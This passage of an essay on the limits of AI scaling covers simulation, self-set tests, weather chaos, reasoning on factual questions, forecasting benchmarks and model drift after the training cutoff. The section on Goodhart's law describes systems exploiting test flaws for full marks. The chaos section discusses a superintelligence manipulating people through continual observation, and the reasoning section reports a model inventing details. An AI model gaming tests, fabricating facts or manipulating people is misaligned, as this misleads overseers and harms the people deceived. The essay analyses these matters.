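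TempoPFN, which Vladyslav Moroshan and colleagues presented in 2025, forecasts series such as electricity use or sales. Programs generated all of its training series, using random processes and a generator based on audio synthesis, among other methods. On public tests of real series, it did better than earlier models trained only on invented data and most models trained on real data. Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues (2024) had found that training their model, Chronos, worked best when about a tenth of the series were invented and the rest real. TempoPFN's results suggest that more varied generators can close much of the gap between training on invented data alone and training on mostly real data. Like TabPFN, TempoPFN needs real input for each forecast, namely the earlier values of the series.

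### How good a simulator has to be

AlphaZero's simulator is exact, because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. Few other activities can be simulated exactly. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that for many real problems, people must first collect data from the world to build an accurate simulator. The simulator then does not remove the need to collect data.

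Lee's main example is Waymo, the self-driving car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo used the real miles to check and improve the simulator, and Lee points out that the cars still had trouble where simulation was hardest. An accurate simulation of a police officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's decisions as well as the movements. In 2025 Waymo overcame one limitation Lee mentions when it began carrying passengers on freeways. But it had also kept collecting real miles, so this does not show that simulation was enough.

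Lee's rocket example raises a harder problem, because engineers cannot simulate a rocket atom by atom and have to decide which details to leave out. To do this safely, they need to know how rockets fail. If nobody yet knows that fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, nobody will put sloshing into the simulator, and a system won't learn to prevent it however long it practises there.

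However, a simulator does not have to match reality exactly. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers varied the size and weight of the cube, the friction and other properties over a wide range, so the control program learned to adjust to the conditions it encountered. On a real hand, it solved cubes with simpler scrambles 60% of the time and those with the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. As with TabPFN, the invented worlds only have to include something close to the real one, and the system then uses real observations to adapt.

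This weakens Lee's argument where the physics is well understood. Engineers measured friction and the strength of steel long ago and can reuse those measurements to simulate new machines, so each new machine needs less fresh data. His argument remains strong where the range of possibilities is unknown, as with a new kind of rocket failure or the behaviour of an opponent in a war. Widening the simulated range does not help much if nobody knows which property to vary.

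### Tests that a system sets itself

An isolated system also has to find out whether it is improving. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would get better at their own tests without getting much better at anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

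Reed's premise is that models become good at what they can practise. For most work, he says, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps of the work itself, so training on it is like teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help where there is no relevant data. The system could not reliably simulate that data either, because it could not check the simulation. Some of the data does not exist yet. For example, nobody can know whether customers will want a new product until they have the chance to buy it.

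He cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems try to fix faults in real software, as evidence that tests can mislead. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system could improve its score on such a test and still produce code that nobody would use.

An imperfect test can still guide real improvement. Suppose a laboratory compares a thousand training methods on a test where each score is the sum of real ability and the effect of the test's quirks, which vary independently along bell curves of equal width. On average, the winner's real ability will exceed the mean by half as much as its score does. Progress made in isolation would then be real but slower than it looked. The outcome is much worse if one of the methods exploits a flaw that earns full marks without any ability. The more thoroughly a system searches for high scores,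 the more likely it is to find such a flaw.

Reed's claim that practice does not carry over between subjects is also too strong. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter code model practised only on code, yet gained 15.2 points in mathematics. On the SPICE study's general reasoning tests, which cover many academic subjects, Absolute Zero's method raised Qwen3-4B's score by about 3 points, while SPICE, which uses documents, raised it by about 7. Skills transfer to some extent, and more so between closely related subjects. These tests cannot show whether practice on code would help a model run a company, which is closer to what Reed has in mind.

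### Where a checker is enough

Reed makes an important exception for coding. In formal mathematics, a proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The checker is a fairly small program that runs on the same computers as the model, and observations of the outside world can't add anything to its result. AlphaProof produced nearly all of its training proofs using such a checker. For this kind of task, the checker is the only environment the system needs, and more computing power lets it make and check more attempts.

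The checker is still part of the environment as defined here, because it is a program outside the model whose results are used to correct the model. But this environment takes almost no resources to run and never goes out of date. A laboratory could copy it into a sealed data centre and let a system improve there for years. The system would then depend on the world only for the axioms, the checker and whatever training gave it its initial abilities.

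A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting or that the formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. The gap between what is checked and what people want is often wider in programming. Running a program in Python shows what it prints, which is all that Absolute Zero's exercises require. Passing a set of tests shows only that the program handles the tested cases, and the SWE-bench results show how far this can be from what users need. Liu, Qi and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal, which they think currently applies only where answers are easy to check.

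### What laboratories buy

For other kinds of work, developers now build practice tasks whose results can be checked. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report from the developer of a model for long office and research tasks, lists training environments alongside parameters, data and compute as something to scale. Each environment includes a set of files, a goal, the actions allowed, a budget and a way to judge the finished work. Some judgements come from tests or recalculation, and others from human reviewers. The developer turns failures on real tasks into new environments, so what the model practises next depends on the outside world.

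Building these environments can take a lot of labour. Reed cites an account from Mechanize, a company that sells them, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. If a week of this work costs $10,000, a billion dollars buys 100,000 environments.

Sums of that size are plausible. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The report does not show what the company went on to spend. The nearest comparison for data from people is Surge AI, which hires people to write and rate training examples. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had earned more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024.

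Such spending suggests that buyers expect more from another billion dollars of environments and human work than from another billion dollars of computing. This is evidence that leading laboratories do not yet consider compute a full substitute for them. It does not show how much the purchases improved the models, or whether later models will need as many. A fall in spending would also be hard to interpret, because models might learn to build the environments more cheaply while still relying on people to decide what counts as good work.

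## What a predictor must observe at the moment it predicts

A model trained through self-play, simulators or practice tasks still needs the facts of each new case, such as the position on a chessboard, a patient's test results or today's weather. Scaling affects this need differently from the need for training data.

### Catching up with a hidden process

*Synchronizing to the Environment* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) describes an agent that has a correct model of its environment but does not know which state the environment is in. Each observation makes some states less likely or rules them out. The paper calls the agent synchronized once it knows the state for certain. From then on, its average loss equals the entropy rate, which no predictor can beat.

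Suppose a machine stands behind a wall. Whenever it is ready, it starts a job in the next minute with probability one half, and every job takes two minutes. A listener can hear whether the machine is running but not whether it is in the first or second minute of a job. After a silent minute the machine must be ready, but after a noisy minute it may be either ready again or halfway through a job.

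Someone who knows these rules but has never listened can only give a one-in-three chance that the machine is halfway through a job, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about its state. On average, listening reduces this to 0.67 bits after one minute, 0.46 after two, 0.23 after four and 0.03 after ten. Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, proved that the average uncertainty falls exponentially for a broad class of processes with finitely many states. In some of these processes, the observer never becomes completely certain. For example, if someone takes turns tossing two coins with different biases, a long record of heads and tails makes it almost certain which coin comes next.

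A predictor that already knows the rules can therefore catch up quickly, but it has to keep observing to stay up to date. A listener who hears a silent minute knows that the machine is ready at that moment. If the listener then walks away, five minutes later they would estimate a 34% chance that the machine is halfway through a job, almost the same as the 33% estimate of someone who never listened.

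A listener who loses track but starts listening again incurs 0.92 bits of extra loss in total, while one who never starts again incurs about 0.25 bits of extra loss every minute, indefinitely. Crutchfield and Feldman call the 0.92 bits the "cost of amnesia", and it equals the mutual information between the past and the future.

Memory can replace a new observation only if what was observed has stayed the same or has changed in a way that the rules determine. The listener does not have to measure the length of a job again, and an astronomer can calculate the next eclipse from old records because chance has almost no effect on it. But whether the machine started a job after the listener left depended on chance, so no record of earlier minutes contains the answer, however large the memory.

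Crutchfield and Feldman also show that an agent overestimates how predictable the environment is when the agent wrongly assumes that it is synchronized. A model that treats an old state as the current one makes the same mistake.

### Why faster computers do not extend the horizon

In the machine example, old observations lose their value because of chance. Old weather observations lose their value too, even though weather follows known physical laws, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small differences between two states grow until the states are no more alike than two random days of the same season.

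Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every τ days. If the error in the starting state is e₀, the error after t days is e₀ × 2^(t/τ). The forecast is useful until this reaches some tolerable error Δ, so it lasts for

t* = τ × log₂(Δ/e₀).

Halving the starting error e₀ extends the forecast by one doubling time, τ days, however small the error already is. If the error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the tolerable level, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measurements ten times as accurate extend it to about thirteen days. The formula doesn't include computer speed, so a machine a thousand times faster produces the same ten-day forecast sooner.

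Computing power can still improve a real forecast by reducing model errors, which the formula leaves out, and by combining scattered measurements into a better estimate of the starting state, which lowers e₀. These improvements end once the model is exact and the estimate uses all the information in the measurements.

The formula may also overestimate the benefit of better measurements. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so errors at small scales should double faster and then spread to larger ones. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by one day, and each later halving extended it by only half as much as the one before, even perfect measurements would add only two days. Meteorologists call this rapid growth of tiny errors the real butterfly effect, and it is the main reason for the traditional view that day-by-day forecasts cannot extend beyond about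 two weeks.

### Weather models without butterflies

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that learning to forecast weather from records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. Today's learned models train on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, and they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would find a past day that closely resembled today and predict that the same weather would follow. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how one state leads to another, and it can apply what it learned in one region to similar events elsewhere. This better learning method greatly reduced the amount of training data needed, but the models still need an estimate of the current weather across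 the whole globe to start each forecast.

The learned models also lack the butterfly effect. After tiny changes to the starting state, their forecasts drift apart much more slowly than physics predicts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found this in four recent models and concluded that such models need better physical constraints. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute it to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of these movements on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth they cause.

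In a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network of the same design trained on the slow variables alone, at longer intervals. A similar pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days and showed much faster growth of small errors.

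Additional observations cannot make the weather harder to predict, since another input can never raise the entropy, so the extra loss must come from how the networks use the detail. The one-hour version of Pangu-Weather also has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, and each run adds some error, so the missing small disturbances may not explain the whole difference. The experiments do show that a coarse description of the present can be enough to forecast large weather systems several days ahead.

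### Better starting states, found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, to search for the starting states that would have produced the best forecasts.

- They ran a forecast from the reanalysis of a given day in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed.
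- They calculated how the error would change with each number in the starting state and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it.
- They repeated this many times, starting with two days of weather and gradually including more.

With the adjusted states, the mean squared error after ten days fell by 86% on average across 732 starting times, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, whose states were adjusted to match 32 days of weather, the error at 15 days was about the same as that of ordinary forecasts at 5 days. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

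Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. The starting state contains over ten million numbers, so adjusting it can do a lot to compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments correct GraphCast's errors as well as errors in the starting state.

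Forecasts adjusted to match the first 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. Hindsight helps to explain their advantage after day 14, even though they were not fitted to that later weather. A forecast that follows the real weather closely up to day 14 has in effect been given an observation of that day, and ordinary forecasts have skill for a week or more after their last observation.

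Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large weather systems, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than meteorologists thought. Based on work by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, another explanation is that errors grow slowly in GraphCast because the model learned from data without the small scales. The experiment cannot fully distinguish between these explanations, although matching real weather for a month is harder than matching another run of the same model.

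If Vonich and Hakim are right, better knowledge of the present could add weeks to forecasts instead of days. This would make observations more valuable, and extra computation would not replace them. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which would require no knowledge of the coming weather, reduced the error by only 1–2%. The rest of the improvement depended on the particular day.

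### Taking observations away

Learned models can do well with fewer observations than conventional systems use. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes a model that forecasts directly from raw measurements by satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. It used about a tenth as many observations as operational systems but had lower errors for several variables and forecast lengths. *OMG-HD* (2024) describes a regional model that beat a conventional American forecast in most comparisons, even when researchers hid up to half of its weather stations. Neighbouring stations often report nearly the same weather, so a model can partly infer a missing reading from the others.

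In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of Aardvark's uncertainty comes from its observations. They produced 49 slightly different forecasts by adding noise to the part of the model that reads the observations and switching off random connections in the part that advances the forecast in time. They then attributed a share of the spread among the forecasts to each part.

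Withholding the most influential satellite instrument raised the share of the spread due to observations by 66–84% over the first four days. But the total spread changed by at most 4%, because observations accounted for only 13% of it after one day and 4% after ten. On this measure, the model's uncertainty comes mainly from its imperfect representation of how weather develops, which more training data or a better architecture could improve.

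That probably understates the importance of observations. The spread in the model's estimate of the present weather was only about 60% of what its errors required, so the estimate understated the uncertainty in the starting state. Its probability forecasts were 71% worse than those of the leading European system after one day, but only 9–17% worse after ten. Almeida and colleagues think poor starting states explain the early gap, since Aardvark receives no data from aircraft or from satellites that measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals.

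Experiments that remove observations can also mislead by understating how much useful information an instrument provides. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that a model may not have learned to use an instrument whose data were often missing during training. Removing the instrument then does little harm.

A better starting state also helps only if the model can use it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) upgraded its physics-based system, which both forecasts the weather and estimates the present state that learned models start from. The system's forecasts improved. ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models* reports that the effect on learned models was neutral or negative without further adaptation, probably because they had trained on states produced by an older system.

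### Chaos as a ceiling on intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They imagine a system with arbitrarily large compute, memory and bandwidth that still has to obey the laws of physics. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum effects make perfect measurement impossible. In a chaotic system, even an atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until it affects events that people care about. Better measurements bring only logarithmic returns, as in the formula above, so extra intelligence soon stops helping with this kind of prediction.

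The argument has also been applied to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain. If this chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

The argument about exact prediction is sound, but it doesn't apply to many other useful predictions. Past records give a good estimate of how many days it will rain next July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might be better at finding such patterns. They make exceptions for systems whose statistics change unpredictably and for systems whose long-run behaviour depends on the starting state.

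Probabilities can also remain useful after a single forecast has lost nearly all its value. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Almeida and colleagues measured how valuable forecasts were to people deciding whether to protect themselves against extremes, such as unusually high or low temperatures. On a scale where 0 is the value of historical averages and 1 is that of a perfect forecast, a single forecast had a value of 0.07 after ten days, while a set of varied forecasts had a value of 0.32. The set gave a better idea of how likely each possibility was, though it did not reveal which would occur.

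The point about manipulation is weaker still, because a manipulator could watch how a person reacts and adjust its next move, without needing to predict the person's behaviour months ahead. A driver stays on the road in much the same way, by making small corrections. This takes only short-range prediction but requires continual observation, so it supports the view that a system needs current input.

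### Thinking longer about a missing fact

A language model can also lack the information it needs, as when someone asks for a fact it hasn't learned. Many recent models can use more compute on a question by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming, where the question usually contains all the information needed.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They varied how long 14 models reasoned about three sets of questions, including SimpleQA, which asks for short facts about subjects from science to art, and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts. The models could not search, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

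For most models, longer reasoning brought little or no improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained a few points between the low and medium settings and no more at the high setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than six points on SimpleQA, mainly because the smallest limit had cut their reasoning short.

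Longer reasoning sometimes led to more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini answered an additional 15% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, the increase was 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case it first guessed that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it stated the year with confidence. Errors fell in two models, mainly because they declined to answer more often rather than because they remembered more.

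Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the results with the data processing inequality. They define an arbitrary fact as one that no general pattern implies, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, let p̂ be the trained model, and let R̂ be its answer after any amount of reasoning. Since the reasoning uses only the question and the model,

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c).

The answer therefore cannot contain more information about the fact than the model acquired in training. For a question with m equally likely answers, this gives a lower limit on the error rate:

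error ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + 1)/log₂ m, with information measured in bits.

A birthday has 366 possible values, or about 8.5 bits. If the model has no information about it, the formula implies an error rate of at least 88%. The actual rate would be 99.7%, since a guess would be right once in 366 tries, so the limit is correct but loose. The same model could work out by reasoning the day of the week for any date it knew, because the calendar determines the answer.

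Most real questions lie between these cases. A person's name and occupation may suggest when they were born, and a model may have stored a fact that it can recall only after generating related ones. The inequality allows a model to improve in either way, so it cannot by itself explain why most of the models failed to improve. The experiment tested models available in 2025, and later models may recall facts better or decline more questions that they can't answer reliably.

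More computation helped GPT-5 mini answer questions about hard-to-find information when the model could use it to find and read new evidence. In a test by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, more computation with a search tool raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

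### What larger models store

A model doesn't need to search for facts it has already stored, and larger models can store more. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figures differ partly because storing a sequence verbatim is a different task from answering questions about facts.

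At 2 bits per parameter, a model with some 60 billion parameters would have room for the birth date of everyone alive, since a date within the last hundred years takes about 15 bits. But it could learn only the dates that appear in its training text, and it would learn them reliably only if they appeared often.

Larger models recall more facts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 does not write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so its advantage came from what it had stored. Such a model still has to observe the facts, but it does so during training. This works only for facts that already existed then and are still true when the question is asked.

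### Forecasting real events

Forecasts of elections, prices and court decisions require both stored knowledge and recent news. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) compared the same model with and without news, using questions from forecasting websites about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.206 without news and 0.186 when the system searched for relevant articles and summarized them. The best system, which combined GPT-4 models, including one with extra training in forecasting, scored 0.179. Replacing the GPT-4 models with GPT-3.5, an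 older and weaker model that had also received such training, gave a score of 0.182. The crowd of human forecasters scored 0.149.

News therefore mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment. Removing it worsened the score by 0.020, while switching to the weaker model worsened it by only 0.003. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 had extra training and the version of GPT-4 without news did not. Tests on past events can also exaggerate the value of search, since a page that appears to date from before the event may have been updated afterwards.

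Training can also make up for some of a model's smaller size. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to forecast events, and it matched much larger commercial models. They found that retrieving news articles helped, and they used a stored collection to keep out later information.

Over several generations, though, models have improved by more than the gain from access to news in Halawi and colleagues' test. ForecastBench is a continuing test that uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that scores on it had improved from 0.131 for GPT-4 to 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, and the institute projected from the trend that the best models would match them around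 the end of 2026. These scores are not directly comparable with those in Halawi and colleagues' test because the questions differ. Newer models also have more recent training data, so part of their progress comes from observing more of the world rather than from size.

Complete forecasting systems have done well against people in open competition. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with 60 questions about coming events. The system uses models from several developers to research each question before it forecasts, so its result shows how well AI can use current information but not how well it would forecast without any.

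## What happens to a fixed model when the world changes

A language model's parameters stay the same after training, while the text it has to predict keeps changing. Without newer information, the model can only describe the world as it was at its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A forecasting system that searches the news can make up for some of what its model missed after training.

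### Predictable change and new events

Drift is change over time in the regularities a model has learned. Suppose a model's probabilities q were exactly right when its training ended. At a later time t, when the true probabilities are p_t, its loss is H(p_t) + KL(p_t‖q). The KL divergence starts at zero and grows as p_t moves away from q. In the two-state weather example, an outdated rule added about 0.45 bits of loss per day.

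The entropy H(p_t) can also rise or fall regardless of the model's age, so researchers compare an old model with a control model on the same test passages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a Classical Chinese model, also recommends this comparison.

Some change is predictable. Text from 2020 implies that a child born in 2010 will turn 16 in 2026 and that the United States will hold a presidential election in November 2028. A model that has learned these regularities needs only today's date to apply them. A larger model may learn more of them, so scale could slow this part of the decay.

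New events add to a frozen model's loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's size. Let D be the text up to the cutoff, N everything recorded since, and Y a word in a passage written today. Given the earlier words of the passage, even the best possible frozen model has an expected log loss I(Y;N|D) higher than the best possible updated one. This difference is the information about Y that only the new records contain.

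A frozen model also incurs a loss every time the same event comes up. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a thousand later articles name the winner without giving other clues. Any forecaster loses 1 bit on the first article. A model that then updates loses nothing more, but a frozen one loses 1 bit on every article.

### An early test on news and science

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained models with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. They trained control models on the same amount of text, some of it from the test years. The paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

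The outdated models' perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. This is an extra loss of 0.06 to 0.15 nats per word, averaged over the two years. The gap widened as the test text got newer. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle.

A model with 448 million parameters had a perplexity 5.5% lower than the smaller outdated model, but its gap with the control model widened at a rate that was not significantly different from the smaller model's. By late 2019, the smaller control model predicted better than the larger outdated one. This is weak evidence about scale in general, because the larger model had only 60% more parameters, both models are tiny by present standards, and failing to detect a difference between two rates does not show that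 they are equal.

The experiments also showed how much current input can help. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the outdated news model had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 for all words. When such a word first appeared in an article, its perplexity was 695. At the second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 if the first was still in the model's working memory, because the model could copy the word. If the first had dropped out of memory, perplexity was 2,719. That is much higher than for first appearances, so the words in this group must have been harder to begin with, and the comparison overstates the benefit of memory.

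In another test, Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained up to the end of 2009, so an old model may be good enough when the input contains the answer.

### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They started with the first snapshot, continued training on each later one in turn, and saved copies along the way, which they tested on text from different months. Because some months are harder to predict than others, they subtracted from each copy's loss the loss of a reference model of the same size that had trained on all the snapshots together.

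On text newer than the training data, loss averaged 0.154 nats per token above the reference for the smaller model and 0.161 for the larger one. On text from the latest month covered by the training data, the differences were only 0.026 and 0.027. Tripling the number of parameters therefore did not reduce the extra loss on newer text.

These averages combine gaps of a month with gaps of more than a decade. If the snapshots were evenly spaced, the average gap would be about 3.7 years, which implies a decay of roughly 0.04 nats per token per year. The Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.11 nats, so a model three times larger could offset nearly three years of drift in its average loss. Tripling the size again would lower the loss by only about 0.08 nats, enough to offset about two years of drift. Neither increase would supply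 facts that emerged after the model's training data was collected.

More training also helped less on later text than on text from the end of the training period. When Li and colleagues doubled the larger model's training from 220 to 440 billion tokens, its excess loss fell by 0.038 nats on text from the latest training month but only by 0.016 on later text.

Some of this measured decay probably has little to do with events. The larger model's excess loss on later text was 0.161 for web pages in general but only 0.109 for news and 0.074 for Wikipedia, even though news depends more on events than most pages do. Changes in page formatting and in the mix of sites in each snapshot probably account for part of the difference. The early copies had also trained on fewer tokens than the reference model.

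The rate varies widely by subject. In tests with the longer training, the excess on later text was 0.175 for the manuals of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library; 0.065 for those of NumPy, an older one; and 0.013 for answers to mathematics questions.

### Models trained only on old text

Models with much earlier cutoffs let researchers study drift over a century. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The loss rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

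A plateau is expected once the old text contains almost no information about which events happen. The timing of the rise is less certain, because some later text got into the training data. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This leak would lower its loss on events of the 1930s and 1940s, so the true decay may begin sooner than the curve shows.

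Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Its loss rose for events after 1913, while the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size, stayed comparatively flat. The rise therefore cannot be due only to later events being harder to describe. Part of it may come from unfamiliar dates, because each test passage included the year and a model trained on text up to 1913 has rarely encountered a date like 1969.

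| Study | Parameters | Period | Extra loss on later text | Did size slow the decay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues | 287 and 448 million | Cutoff 2017, tested on 2018–2019 | 0.06–0.15 nats per word for the smaller model | No difference detected |
| Li and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | Web pages from 2013–2024 | 0.154 and 0.161 nats per token | No |
| Levine and colleagues | 13 billion | Cutoff 1930, events up to about 2010 | Rises, then levels off | Not yet measured |
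| Luo and colleagues | 7.24 billion | Cutoff 1913, events up to 2025 | Rises after the cutoff | One size only |

In the available evidence, larger models have a lower loss at every date, but their loss rises no more slowly over time. The two comparisons of size cover at most a threefold range, so a model hundreds of times larger might still predict more of the change.

Scale may help more when the input contains examples of what is new. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Python appeared six decades after the models' cutoff. Performance improved slowly with scale, but so far every correct answer has been a single simple line or a small change to an example. One model reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

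### Updating a model without retraining it

The direct remedy for drift is to keep training the model. Lazaridou and colleagues adjusted their outdated models as new documents arrived. On one news collection, perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but on all words it fell only from 22.5 to 22.2. On scientific abstracts, perplexity fell from 23.1 to 21.0, slightly below the control model's 21.4. Adjusting 198,000 parameters worked almost as well as adjusting all 287 million. But the updated models became worse at predicting older text.

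Li and colleagues found the same problem on the web. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on each new month's pages had an excess loss of 0.082 on older months. Using older pages for half of each month's training and gradually reducing the size of the training steps lowered this to −0.002. With 440 billion tokens in total, this method did about as well on general web text as seven models trained from scratch, roughly one every two years, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens, and it used 2.6 times less compute.

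The best balance of old and new text depends on the subject. The excess loss on current PyTorch manuals rose from −0.002 to 0.032 when older pages made up half of each month's training, with no other change to the method. Many of the older pages predated the library. Each monthly update used about 3 billion tokens, less than 3% of the initial training. Updating can therefore take little compute, but it still needs new text every month.

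### The big world hypothesis

A model that has learned the world's rules may still need updates, even if those rules never change. The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, holds that the world is far bigger than any agent, meaning a system that observes and acts. An agent that cannot store everything relevant has to keep what it needs now and replace it as its situation changes.

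Suppose a forecaster moves every year to one of a hundred towns at random, and each town has its own fixed weather rule. A forecaster who can remember only ten rules has to relearn one after about 90% of moves, even though no town's climate ever changes. Remembering fifty rules reduces this to about half of moves. A forecaster who can remember all hundred can eventually stop learning, so the hypothesis depends on the world being too big for any agent to do this.

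Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, express the idea with mutual information. Let U_t be what the agent has stored at time t, and X_{t+1} its next observation. The world is non-stationary for this agent if

I(X_{t+1}; X_{t+2:∞} | U_t)

does not fall to zero over time. New observations then keep bringing information about the future that the agent has not stored. For an observer who remembered the whole past, the same quantity could be zero. An agent that stops learning in such a world loses this information and predicts worse than it could.

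In Kumar and colleagues' definition of a big world, the lowest possible error falls as 1/c^k, where c is the agent's capacity. If k is 1, ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error. No finite capacity removes the error entirely. They took this pattern from the scaling laws of language models and proposed it as a requirement for test environments, but they did not measure whether the real world follows it.

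### A formal version of the hypothesis

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* models the agent as an automaton inside a larger computation, and derives a limit on its capacity from that model rather than assuming one. One such computation is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours. The agent occupies a finite region, so it has a finite number of internal states. If it received no input and followed fixed rules, it would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same sequence of states forever.

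The paper measures an agent's ability to keep adapting by its *interactivity*,

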